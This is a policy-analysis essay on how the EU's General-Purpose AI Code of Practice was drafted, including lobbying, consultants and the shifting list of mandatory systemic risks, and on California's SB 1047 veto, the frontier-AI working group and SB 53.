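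Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, rejected the charge of privileged access. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports him saying that no one had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had used "the same channels". The AI Office's own call contradicts the claim about channels. Article 56 offered a better defence, since it gives providers a more prominent role than everyone else, but Regnier did not use it.

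Both sides could quote figures in their favour. Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, technology lawyers writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, put model providers at around 4% of all participants. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the developers. Corporate Europe Observatory counted organisations instead. The AI Office had approved nearly 400, and a little over 30 companies, 15 of them American, were listed for the provider workshops. By that count, providers made up roughly 8%. The remaining 350 or so organisations included rights groups, academics, and large and small European businesses. Neither percentage is a good measure of influence, since 30 companies in a small meeting with the drafters can achieve more than several hundred people who vote on questions.

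The imbalance may have grown towards the end. The process paused after criticism of the third draft, and the AI Office held further consultations with providers. In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stages. The Code appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

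The Commission and the member states, which sit together on the AI Board, decided whether to approve the Code. The Commission issued a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, and its *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that both bodies found the Code adequate. They could have rejected it, but the duties were due to take effect the next day, and a rejection would have left companies without any agreed way to show compliance. The Commission used the same arrangement again in autumn 2025, when it set up two more working groups under appointed chairs to write a second code, on making AI-generated content recognisable.

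### The complaint that the chairs were too academic

Padova and Thess called the panel "academically skewed" in November 2024. They feared that professors would write rules that companies could not apply and regulators could not enforce, and that few providers would then sign the code. Their fear about signatures did not come true, since Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed.

The biographies also show more practical experience than the complaint implies. Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Rajkumar had been a software engineer at start-ups before he became a government adviser, and Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament. The AI Office appointed no current employees of model providers, but its independence rule probably excluded them.

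Ebers makes the narrower point that many of those leading the drafting had no legal expertise and no experience of technical standardisation. The table supports this, though Ziosi's work on standards is a partial exception. The only two law professors both worked on copyright. The biographies describe none of the nine people on the systemic-risk groups as a lawyer, although these groups were writing a text that would guide the enforcement of a statute.

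Some critics also objected to the chairs' nationality. MediaLaws reports a debate about "foreign influence", because several chairs were neither EU citizens nor attached to EU institutions. Before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer had argued that many of the leading specialists in AI safety worked outside the EU, and that well-known international names would make it easier for non-European companies to accept the code. Their argument is persuasive on technical competence but does not address accountability, because European voters could not remove a professor in either Vienna or Montreal.

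### The legal objection: no procedure and no mandate for new duties

Ebers's main argument is legal. Regulation 1025/2012 governs how European standards bodies write harmonised standards, but the Code's drafters had only Article 56. He expects the European Court of Justice to treat the Code as part of EU law, as it treats harmonised standards, and concludes that the drafting had to meet the demands of the rule of law. He thinks it did not, because there were no procedural rules, no meaningful input from the European Parliament and no oversight by member states.

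Ebers's comparison with standards goes a little too far, because under the call only a harmonised standard carries a presumption of compliance. He also understates the contact with elected politicians and governments. The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a briefing for the AI Board on 10 December 2024, an invitation from Parliament to the chairs the next day, and two meetings between the chairs and a Board subgroup in early 2025. But a briefing is much weaker than a right to amend, and no published rule required the chairs to change anything afterwards.

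Ebers argues that the third draft created duties that the legislators had never agreed to. It required providers of models with systemic risk to obtain an external assessment before release, while the Act requires them to evaluate and adversarially test their models but does not require outsiders to do it. The draft also asked providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether protected content in their data came from a crawler that obeyed robots.txt, the file in which websites state what automated programs may collect. Industry had made the same complaint about the first draft. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a blog post from a technology trade association, claimed that lawmakers had explicitly rejected mandatory third-party assessment during the negotiations. Ebers objects to the proposals, without calling them unreasonable, because the Commission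 would approve the Code through an implementing act, and the Court has held that such acts may neither amend nor supplement a law.

The chairs' defenders can point to Article 56, under which codes should cover "at least" the statutory duties and set out "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing risk. Any method for carrying out a vague duty will contain details that the statute lacks, and a company that dislikes the Code's method may use another. This defence is fairly convincing for a choice between two kinds of test, but less so for external assessment if legislators considered the idea and voted it down, because the chairs would then have been reopening a political decision rather than filling a technical gap. The Code is voluntary, but that doesn't remove the problem, since the AI Office will probably judge every other method against it.

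Drafters without a clear mandate can also ask for less than the law requires. In October 2025 the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. According to *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025), he objected that the Code excuses companies that lack data on their models' energy use, although the Act makes disclosure binding. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into energy data a year later. The title of her announcement, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (European Ombudsman, 2026), suggests that she thought the Commission had more to do.

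### The consultants

The AI Office hired a consortium to help the unpaid chairs, made up of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and had given it a partner award in late 2024, when work on the Code was already under way. Earlier reports had said that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, who paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

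How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. The call had provided for "logistical and administrative tasks, such as consolidating inputs". Insiders told the campaigners that the consortium managed communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments before they were used in the drafts. The last task is sensitive because the chairs had other jobs and only a few weeks between drafts. They could not easily read every submission in full, so they might never have seen a point that a summary left out. Padova and Thess, who wanted providers to have more influence, had warned of this in November 2024, so on this point they agreed with the anti-lobbying groups. However, nobody has produced a summary that distorted the comments, and Wavestone declined to specify its tasks.

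Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the campaigners that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties to an industry are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was legal but possibly problematic politically or democratically. He added that it would be important to know whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

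The two groups complained to the Ombudsman in May 2025. They argued that the Commission's own tender terms excluded bidders with conflicting interests, Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They had some reason for optimism, because the Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. No decision on their complaint has come to light. The three ongoing AI inquiries that Anjinho named in 2026 concerned the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and gaps between the Act and the Code, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

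## How the Code's list of mandatory risks changed between drafts

The drafts of November and December 2024 required every company that signed the Code to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. In March 2025 the chairs moved it to a secondary list that companies could mostly ignore, and in July they partly reversed this change. Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation stayed mandatory throughout. Critics blamed lobbying by Google and Microsoft, while the chairs cited the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The chairs' outlook may also explain the change, since nearly all of those who worked on systemic risk had a background in AI safety or frontier models.

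### The list in four versions

The mandatory list matters because each risk on it creates work for companies. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a company to take several steps for each risk it identifies. It must write scenarios of how its model could cause the harm, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company must do all this before it puts the model on the market.

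| Risk | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory, including disinformation | Mandatory, if large-scale and harmful | Mandatory | Mandatory |
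| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Only if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Company must examine it, then decide whether it is systemic |
| Other fundamental-rights risks, such as privacy | Company "may" add them | Company must consider them | Same as discrimination | Same as discrimination |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) had six mandatory risks, because the chairs counted automated AI research (using models to speed up the development of further models) separately from loss of control. They evidently expected the list to grow, since they asked in a box of open questions which risks to add. They also asked how to handle AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

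The list shrank to five risks in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, where the chairs merged automated research into "loss of human oversight". They also published the criteria they had used. Some came from the statute. Others gave priority to harm that arrives quickly, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse or can be caused by only a few people. The rest were practical, such as whether the company that makes the model can assess the risk. Discrimination stayed mandatory, but the chairs limited it to a model's own tendencies and left out deliberate misuse.

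The November draft already divided risks into a stronger and a weaker category, although Corporate Europe Observatory dates the division to this December draft. The December wording on the weaker category was firmer, because companies now had to consider risks that they previously "may" have added. The December draft also introduced a separate heading for these risks, "additional risks for consideration". This gave companies that disliked a mandatory risk an obvious place to ask the chairs to move it.

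The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) renamed the weaker category "other types of risks for potential consideration". A company had to select a risk from this category only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

### What "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means

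The condition comes from Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the models. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown.

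On a narrow reading, a risk counts only if it arises from something only the most advanced models can do. Helping an amateur design a dangerous pathogen clearly counts, but ranking job applicants unfairly does not, because much simpler software has done that for years. On a broad reading, the phrase mainly identifies which models the rules cover. Once a model is powerful enough, its provider has to assess every large-scale risk it poses, including any that a weaker model could also pose.

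The narrow reading fits the grammar better, since "specific" describes the risk, not the model. But it is hard to apply strictly. In March the chairs gave large-scale fraud as an example of harmful manipulation, and fraud doesn't require a frontier model. A more workable test would be whether greater capability makes a risk substantially worse. Discrimination might then qualify, depending on the evidence.

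The European office of the Centre for Democracy and Technology cites research on prejudice against African-American English in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025). Larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against people who used it. One line of research on one dialect can't establish a general rule, but it does undermine the assumption that bias has nothing to do with a model's sophistication.

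The Act's preamble supports the broad reading, since Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that general-purpose models can pose. A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it, so neither side had a text that settled the question.

### The chairs' reasons and the replies

The chairs gave two reasons for the March change in a note beneath the new list. They had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also thought other rules dealt better with some of the removed risks, which they still considered serious. They named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

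The argument that other laws already cover a risk has no basis in the definition in Article 3(65), which does not exclude risks on that ground. The chairs also kept weapons on the list, although criminal law and export controls already deal with them. The argument is sensible as policy if other laws do cover the risks left off the list, but CDT devotes most of its paper to arguing that they don't.

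Its strongest example concerns the difference between a model and a system built on it. Suppose a small firm builds recruitment software on another company's model. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, so the firm must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by giving users technical information. If bias comes from the model, the firm may be able to do little about it. The Act also requires checks for bias in training data, but according to CDT this duty applies to the model's maker only if it is also the provider of the high-risk system.

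The other laws have gaps too. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments that cover fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to a short list of dominant companies and requires no such assessment. Under the GDPR, regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data at all. (CDT overstates its case in one place, where it claims that the chairs had dropped environmental risk altogether. They had kept it as an example in the weaker category.)

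Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the European Writers' Council, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Their open letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, pointed out that the change would also weaken other parts of the Code. Outside assessors would examine only the risks the company itself had selected, so a company that left out discrimination would also avoid an independent check on it. Businesses using the model might not learn about the risk either.

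On their website, though not in the draft's own note, the chairs had explained that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a framework that "many companies are already using". The letter's signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks the chairs cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. This is a good reply, because a company's existing practice is weak evidence of what a later law requires.

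In late March, the politicians who had negotiated the Act also wrote to Virkkunen. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes their alarm that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary". The signatories were Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the member states under the Spanish presidency, and seven current and former MEPs from four political groups. They argued that the chairs had confused the question of which models are powerful enough to fall under the rules with the question of which risks their makers must then assess, and that high-impact capabilities are relevant only to the first. They added that only the legislature may settle the essential rules of a law, so a code could not narrow them.

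Their agreement across party lines is good evidence of what the legislators had wanted, but less conclusive about what they enacted. A court would start with the words of Article 3(65), where these same negotiators had agreed to a definition that ties the risk to the capabilities. The word "voluntary" also simplifies the March text, which still required a company to select a rights risk that met both conditions, though the company itself would judge whether it did.

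### Did the chairs' outlook, lobbying or the law decide the change?

Process tracing means testing explanations of a decision by looking for the documents and the sequence of events that we would expect if each were true. If the chairs' outlook shaped the list, the most catastrophic dangers should appear early and survive every round, and the chairs' criteria should favour them. If lobbying shaped it, the companies should have asked for the change beforehand, and the chairs should have granted other requests from the same companies. If a reading of the law shaped it, the chairs should have applied the statutory test consistently, and before the companies pressed for it.

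The documents partly support the outlook explanation. Weapons, cyber offence and loss of control appear in every version. In December the chairs adopted speed, irreversibility and a small number of actors as criteria. These fit an engineered pandemic much better than discrimination, which usually builds up through many small decisions. A panel of anti-discrimination lawyers would probably have chosen other criteria.

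But the same people had put discrimination on the list in November and kept it in December, so an unchanged outlook cannot by itself explain why they removed it in March. The AI Office had also given them a first proposal for the list. Some of the chairs had taken discrimination seriously in their own work. Ziosi's doctoral research was on algorithmic bias, and Bengio's International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described biased outputs as a well-established harm.

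Several unnamed model providers lobbied the chairs to take large-scale discrimination off the mandatory list. Their *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is marked confidential, argues that this risk "is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities" and depends heavily on how others deploy the model. The chairs' note makes essentially the same two arguments. According to the German parliament's Lobbyregister, Google Germany (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) sent the paper to the German digital ministry on 25 February, two weeks before the March draft (*Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens*, 2025).

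Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had seen separate papers in which Google and Microsoft asked for this change in identical wording. They concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions down to minute details. The joint paper probably explains the match, because it contains, almost word for word, two phrases that the campaigners quote from the companies' papers: one about having to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and one about reversing the burden of proof in copyright. If both companies submitted the shared text, the identical wording shows that they coordinated, which the joint paper states openly, but not that the chairs changed the list because the companies asked.

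A comparison with the companies' other requests is more informative.

| Request or objection in the joint paper | What the chairs did in March |
|---|---|
| Take discrimination off the mandatory list | Accepted |
| Replace the fixed six-monthly evaluations | Accepted, with more flexible triggers |
| Stop requiring monitoring of retired models | Accepted |
| Stop tying documentation to the number of users | Accepted |
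| Make outside risk assessment optional | Refused, and strengthened the requirement |

The paper contains dozens of requests, so this does not show what share of them were granted. Some of the concessions were also reasonable. As the chairs acknowledged, a company cannot easily monitor a retired model that it released for anyone to download. But the chairs did not concede on outside assessment, one of the points the companies cared about most, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply wrote down what industry wanted.

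The strongest evidence that lobbying alone does not explain the change comes from the companies themselves. They wrote that the chairs had already suggested, in an open question on the feedback form for the December draft, removing discrimination from the list. Feedback was due by 15 January, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). If the companies described the form correctly, the idea was under discussion before they wrote their joint paper.

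It may still have come from industry. The chairs had received 354 written comments on the November draft and had held workshops with the providers. In the joint paper, the companies thanked the chairs for considering earlier concerns and welcomed the removal of "misinformation" and "homogenization of knowledge" from the entry on manipulation. The chairs had asked in November what to add, but in the feedback form they apparently asked about a removal, so somebody had given them a reason to reconsider in between. The uncirculated workshop minutes might show who it was.

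The political climate also changed in those months. Meta announced in February that it would not sign, as Nemitz and Oueslati recall. At the Paris AI summit that month, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could kill the technology, and Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Chairs who wanted signatures had good reason to shorten the list, even if no company had mentioned discrimination. (The US government's own letter against the Code, which Euronews (2025) reported on 30 April, came too late to explain the March draft.)

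There is also early evidence for the legal explanation. In November the chairs asked what should make a risk systemic, and the first criterion they published in December was that it should be specific to high-impact capabilities. In a box in the December draft, the AI Office warned that all providers, including those that did not sign the Code, needed the same interpretation of systemic risk. It suggested that the lists might belong in its own guidelines. The office was therefore already uneasy about the chairs defining a statutory term, regardless of Google's view.

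The chairs kept discrimination on the list in December but removed it in March, applying the same statutory criterion both times, although the law had not changed. They may have read it more carefully, or the AI Office's lawyers may have advised them, but neither the chairs nor the Office has published such advice. The chairs also appealed to other laws, which suggests that they did not consider the definition sufficient on its own.

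Lobbying and the legal reading would have led to almost the same March text, because the companies made a legal argument. The chairs would have written much the same note whether they adopted the narrow reading on their own or took it from the joint paper. The chairs' outlook is also hard to separate from industry influence. Company safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, which are also the main concerns of researchers who worry about catastrophe. When the chairs modelled the Code on those frameworks, they may have been following their own priorities, accommodating the companies, or both.

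On balance, pressure from industry and politics best explains why the change came in March, and the Act's wording gave the chairs a defensible way to make it. The chairs' outlook may explain why they gave up discrimination as a mandatory risk more readily than they gave up outside assessment, but this is an inference from what they conceded, since no document records them ranking the two. They have not published any replies to individual comments, which would be the best test of all three explanations.

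### Late changes and the July compromise

The March draft satisfied neither side. In an industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the companies welcomed several improvements but still found some provisions too complex or beyond the scope of the Act. The chairs published no further draft before the final text four months later. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati criticised privileged access that, by their account, consisted of bilateral meetings and an exclusive look at the latest version.

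After the Code was published, MEPs who had worked on the Act protested against last-minute changes, which they attributed to the Commission. They objected above all to weaker provisions on public transparency and on assessing and reducing risk. If they were right, the independent experts named on the cover did not decide the Code's contents alone. But earlier drafts, issued under the chairs' names, had already weakened the transparency provisions. The December draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. The March draft required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Without the versions from May and June, outsiders cannot tell how much the Commission changed at the end.

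The final text moved some way towards the critics' position on the list of risks. It kept the four mandatory risks and added a process that every signatory must follow to identify others. The company compiles a list of possible risks under five headings taken from Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It then analyses each risk and decides which are systemic. If it decides that a risk to fundamental rights is systemic, that risk goes through the same cycle of scenarios, testing and safeguards as the risk of a biological weapon.

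The main change from the March draft is that a company must now look for risks to fundamental rights. Previously, it could argue that it had not foreseen one. It must also take into account any information on these risks from the AI Office, the EU Scientific Panel and incident reports. Samwald and colleagues also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk that companies consider, and kept discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that can create systemic risk.

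The final text kept the narrow reading, however. It lists being specific to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, alongside significant impact and the ability to spread. A company can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that less advanced models discriminate too, and decide not to assess the risk further. The MEPs had asked that companies be required to assess these risks, but the Code only requires them to consider whether to do so. Whether that is enough now depends largely on the AI Office, which receives the companies' reports and can issue guidance on how to interpret the definition.

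## California's working group and the law that followed its report

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, and asked three academics to help the state find another approach. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. The three led a working group that published a report of principles in June 2025; unlike the chairs of the EU Code, they did not have to write rules. Legislators used parts of the report in a narrower law, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The group took catastrophic risk seriously despite Li's opposition to SB 1047. Legislators later dropped some of the checks it favoured while negotiating SB 53.

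### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold for presumed systemic risk under the EU AI Act. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely before training it, and had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm" before releasing it. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Legal Dive gives as examples mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million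 in damage.

Under SB 1047, an outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have updated the list of models covered. If a model killed or injured people or damaged property, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. The bill would therefore have held companies responsible for how well they controlled the risk as well as for what they told the public about it.

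### The researchers for and against the bill

Bengio, Hinton, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the University of California, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that the next generation of AI posed "severe risks" if companies developed it without enough care (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). They called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it created no licensing regime. A month later, employees of leading AI companies also backed the bill, warning that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

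In an opinion piece for Fortune, Li (2024) made four main objections to the bill. It would hold a model's original developer liable for misuse that nobody could predict. Its shutdown rule would deter people from building on open-source models, which they can download and modify, because those models might later be shut down. Universities, which depend on open models, would suffer most. "Most alarmingly", the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes and used an arbitrary threshold to decide which models it covered.

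Li's objection to the shutdown rule is the weakest. Amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted, so a company did not need a way to switch off copies that other people had downloaded. The journalist Garrison Lovely called this part of her argument false (*With Newsom’s veto, big tech beats democracy*). Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, although she expected this to change if universities got more funding. Her worry about liability was better founded, because the bill's test was whether a risk was "unreasonable", and a developer could not know in advance how a court would read that word.

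Li wrote in her op-ed that she was "not anti-AI governance" and offered to help Wiener draft a better law. She opposed this bill, but the op-ed is poor evidence of what she thought about catastrophic risk, because she did not say that an AI catastrophe was unlikely. Members of Congress who wanted a veto were blunter, calling the bill "skewed" towards "hypothetical existential risks", Roll Call (2024) reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, sided with Li and described the bill as "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024).

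### The veto and the group's remit

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size, although small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even outside high-risk settings. He would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

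Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill and that any suggestion it ignored the evidence was "patently absurd" (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). He also complained that Newsom had not raised these criticisms while the bill could still be amended. Newsom's concern that small models could be dangerous called for a broader law, while his concern about innovation called for a narrower one, and asking experts for a report let him postpone that choice.

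Newsom announced the working group on the same day. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the group was to help develop "workable guardrails for deploying GenAI". It would focus on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models", covering their capabilities and "attendant risks".

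The remit's words "empirical" and "trajectory" fit together awkwardly. In 2024 the empirical evidence on AI risk consisted mostly of test results and recorded incidents, which are better evidence of present harms than of future ones, while a trajectory is a forecast. Depending on whether its members were sceptical or worried, a group could have stressed the first word and dismissed loss of control as speculation, or stressed the second and built its report on forecasts. The remit also set no limit on how large or remote the "attendant risks" could be.

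The word "deploying" could also have ruled out training and the use of models inside the companies that make them, but the co-leads read their task as covering "deployment, use, and governance". "Frontier" narrowed the subject much more. In the final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental cost of data centres and many kinds of misuse, and explained that the group had understood Newsom's request to exclude them. Opponents of SB 1047 had said it neglected everyday harms, but Newsom asked the group to consider the same kind of model as the bill.

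The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models left every binding decision to the legislature: which companies to cover, what they must do, which agency supervises them and what happens if they disobey. It took no position on any bill, and neither Newsom nor the legislators had to respond to its advice. Its December 2024 plan, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), scheduled a draft for early 2025, consultations and a final report by the summer, and the group kept to this timetable.

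### The co-leads and the writing team

Newsom's announcement contained no selection criteria, open call or conflict-of-interest rule. It included a statement from each co-lead, none of which mentioned SB 1047. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court, spoke of enormous benefits and "real risks that require sustained, careful judgment". Researchers at Carnegie, a think tank, had written about both sides of the debate. After the veto, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that no law required companies to test their models before release, but this was the institute's commentary, not Cuéllar's. Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley, wanted to nurture "a robust innovation economy" while protecting people from "grave harms". Li said that governing AI required scientific evidence.

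Li had the most obvious private interest. She had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had fought the bill. Lovely points out that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited her op-ed mentioned this. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) quotes Li's reply to the charge of a conflict of interest. She argued that it would be ironic to design safeguards without the people who build AI, and that if start-up founders had a conflict, so did the leaders of the big technology companies, who had more influence.

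That complaint about big companies is fair, but it does not remove her own conflict of interest. The report's title page lists Stanford as her only affiliation. The EU's independence rule might well have kept her from chairing a group on the Code.

The 23 people named as co-leads, lead writers, senior advisers or members of the writing group all came from three institutions. Fourteen listed Stanford, five Berkeley and four the Carnegie Endowment. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie. Bommasani and Anka Reuel, another member of the writing group, were vice-chairs of the EU Code at the same time. Dawn Song, a senior adviser, had written a paper with Bengio and Hinton on managing extreme AI risks.

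The 24 outside reviewers of the draft were more varied. Bengio and Lessig had signed the letter supporting SB 1047. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, was among the bill's critics in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Another reviewer, Narayanan, regards AI as a normal technology.

### Did Newsom favour sceptics of the vetoed bill?

The case for saying so rests mainly on Li, the bill's best-known academic opponent, whom Newsom named first when he announced the group. None of the three co-leads was a declared supporter. If Newsom had wanted leaders from both camps, he could have chosen a supporter such as Russell, who worked at the same university as Chayes.

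The other reading is that Newsom wanted people whom both sides would trust. The varied list of reviewers and the friendly reception of the draft fit this reading, but they are weak evidence of his motives because both reflect what the group did after he appointed it.

Newsom may simply have turned to institutions he knew, an explanation that fits the announcement at least as well. Berkeley and Stanford had already worked with the state under his 2023 executive order on generative AI, and both Chayes and Li described the new task as a continuation of that partnership. Li's presence also made the veto easier to defend, and Newsom's advisers almost certainly noticed that. But nothing in the public record suggests that Newsom asked any of the three how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

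### From the March draft to the June report

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025, calling for more transparency from AI companies, independent evaluation of their models and protection for whistleblowers. CalMatters found people on both sides who liked it. Wiener praised its balance and said he might use parts of it in SB 53, a scaled-down version of his old bill. A lobbyist for the Computer & Communications Industry Association approved of the group's careful survey of existing law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had backed SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted "more specific proposals". The harshest critic was Jonathan Mehta Stein, who campaigned for laws against election deepfakes. He thought the group was mostly telling California to wait and see, which could delay bills on harms already documented.

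The public had three weeks to comment. The group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society. The group summarised the comments without naming anyone, so outsiders cannot trace a change in the text to a particular company or campaigner, a weakness the EU Code shares.

Some of the changes match the comments. Several people had asked what counted as an "adverse event", the group's term for an incident that companies should report. The final report puts more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports do not obscure serious ones. Commenters disagreed about computing thresholds, and the group became more critical of using them alone. It also added material on whistleblowers who are not employees and on models that companies use internally before release.

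The most important addition was new evidence of danger. Bommasani and Singer's team wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even since March. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The fact that much of this evidence came from the companies themselves supported the group's case that outsiders should be able to check it.

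The final report sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". It recommends that policymakers weigh benefits against risks, use many kinds of evidence and build safety in early. It also recommends public disclosure, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting adverse events. Under the last principle, any threshold should fit the purpose of the rule. For example, a law meant to spare start-ups could exempt small firms, while a law against dangerous capabilities should use test results.

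### Evidence for risks that nobody has observed

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and the group interpreted the term broadly. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence-based policy can rest on theory, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as on recorded harm. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They accept that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm from AI, but say the stakes for inaction are "extremely high" if those who fear the most extreme risks are right.

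They support this with three historical examples. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and later users inherited its security flaws. Tobacco companies knew that smoking was harmful and paid for research that cast doubt on it. Oil companies modelled global warming accurately but told the public that the science was uncertain. They argue that earlier action or disclosure would have prevented some of the harm in each case.

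The nuclear comparison proves less than the working group suggests. Physicists could predict an explosion from a well-tested theory, and there is no comparable theory of how an AI system might escape human control. The three histories are also a selective sample, since the warnings in all of them turned out to be right. A fair test would include technologies that experts feared but that proved harmless, because governments have to act before they know whether the fears are justified. Some commenters made a related point by asking for examples of failed policies. Others objected that AI companies, unlike tobacco firms, already publish safety reports.

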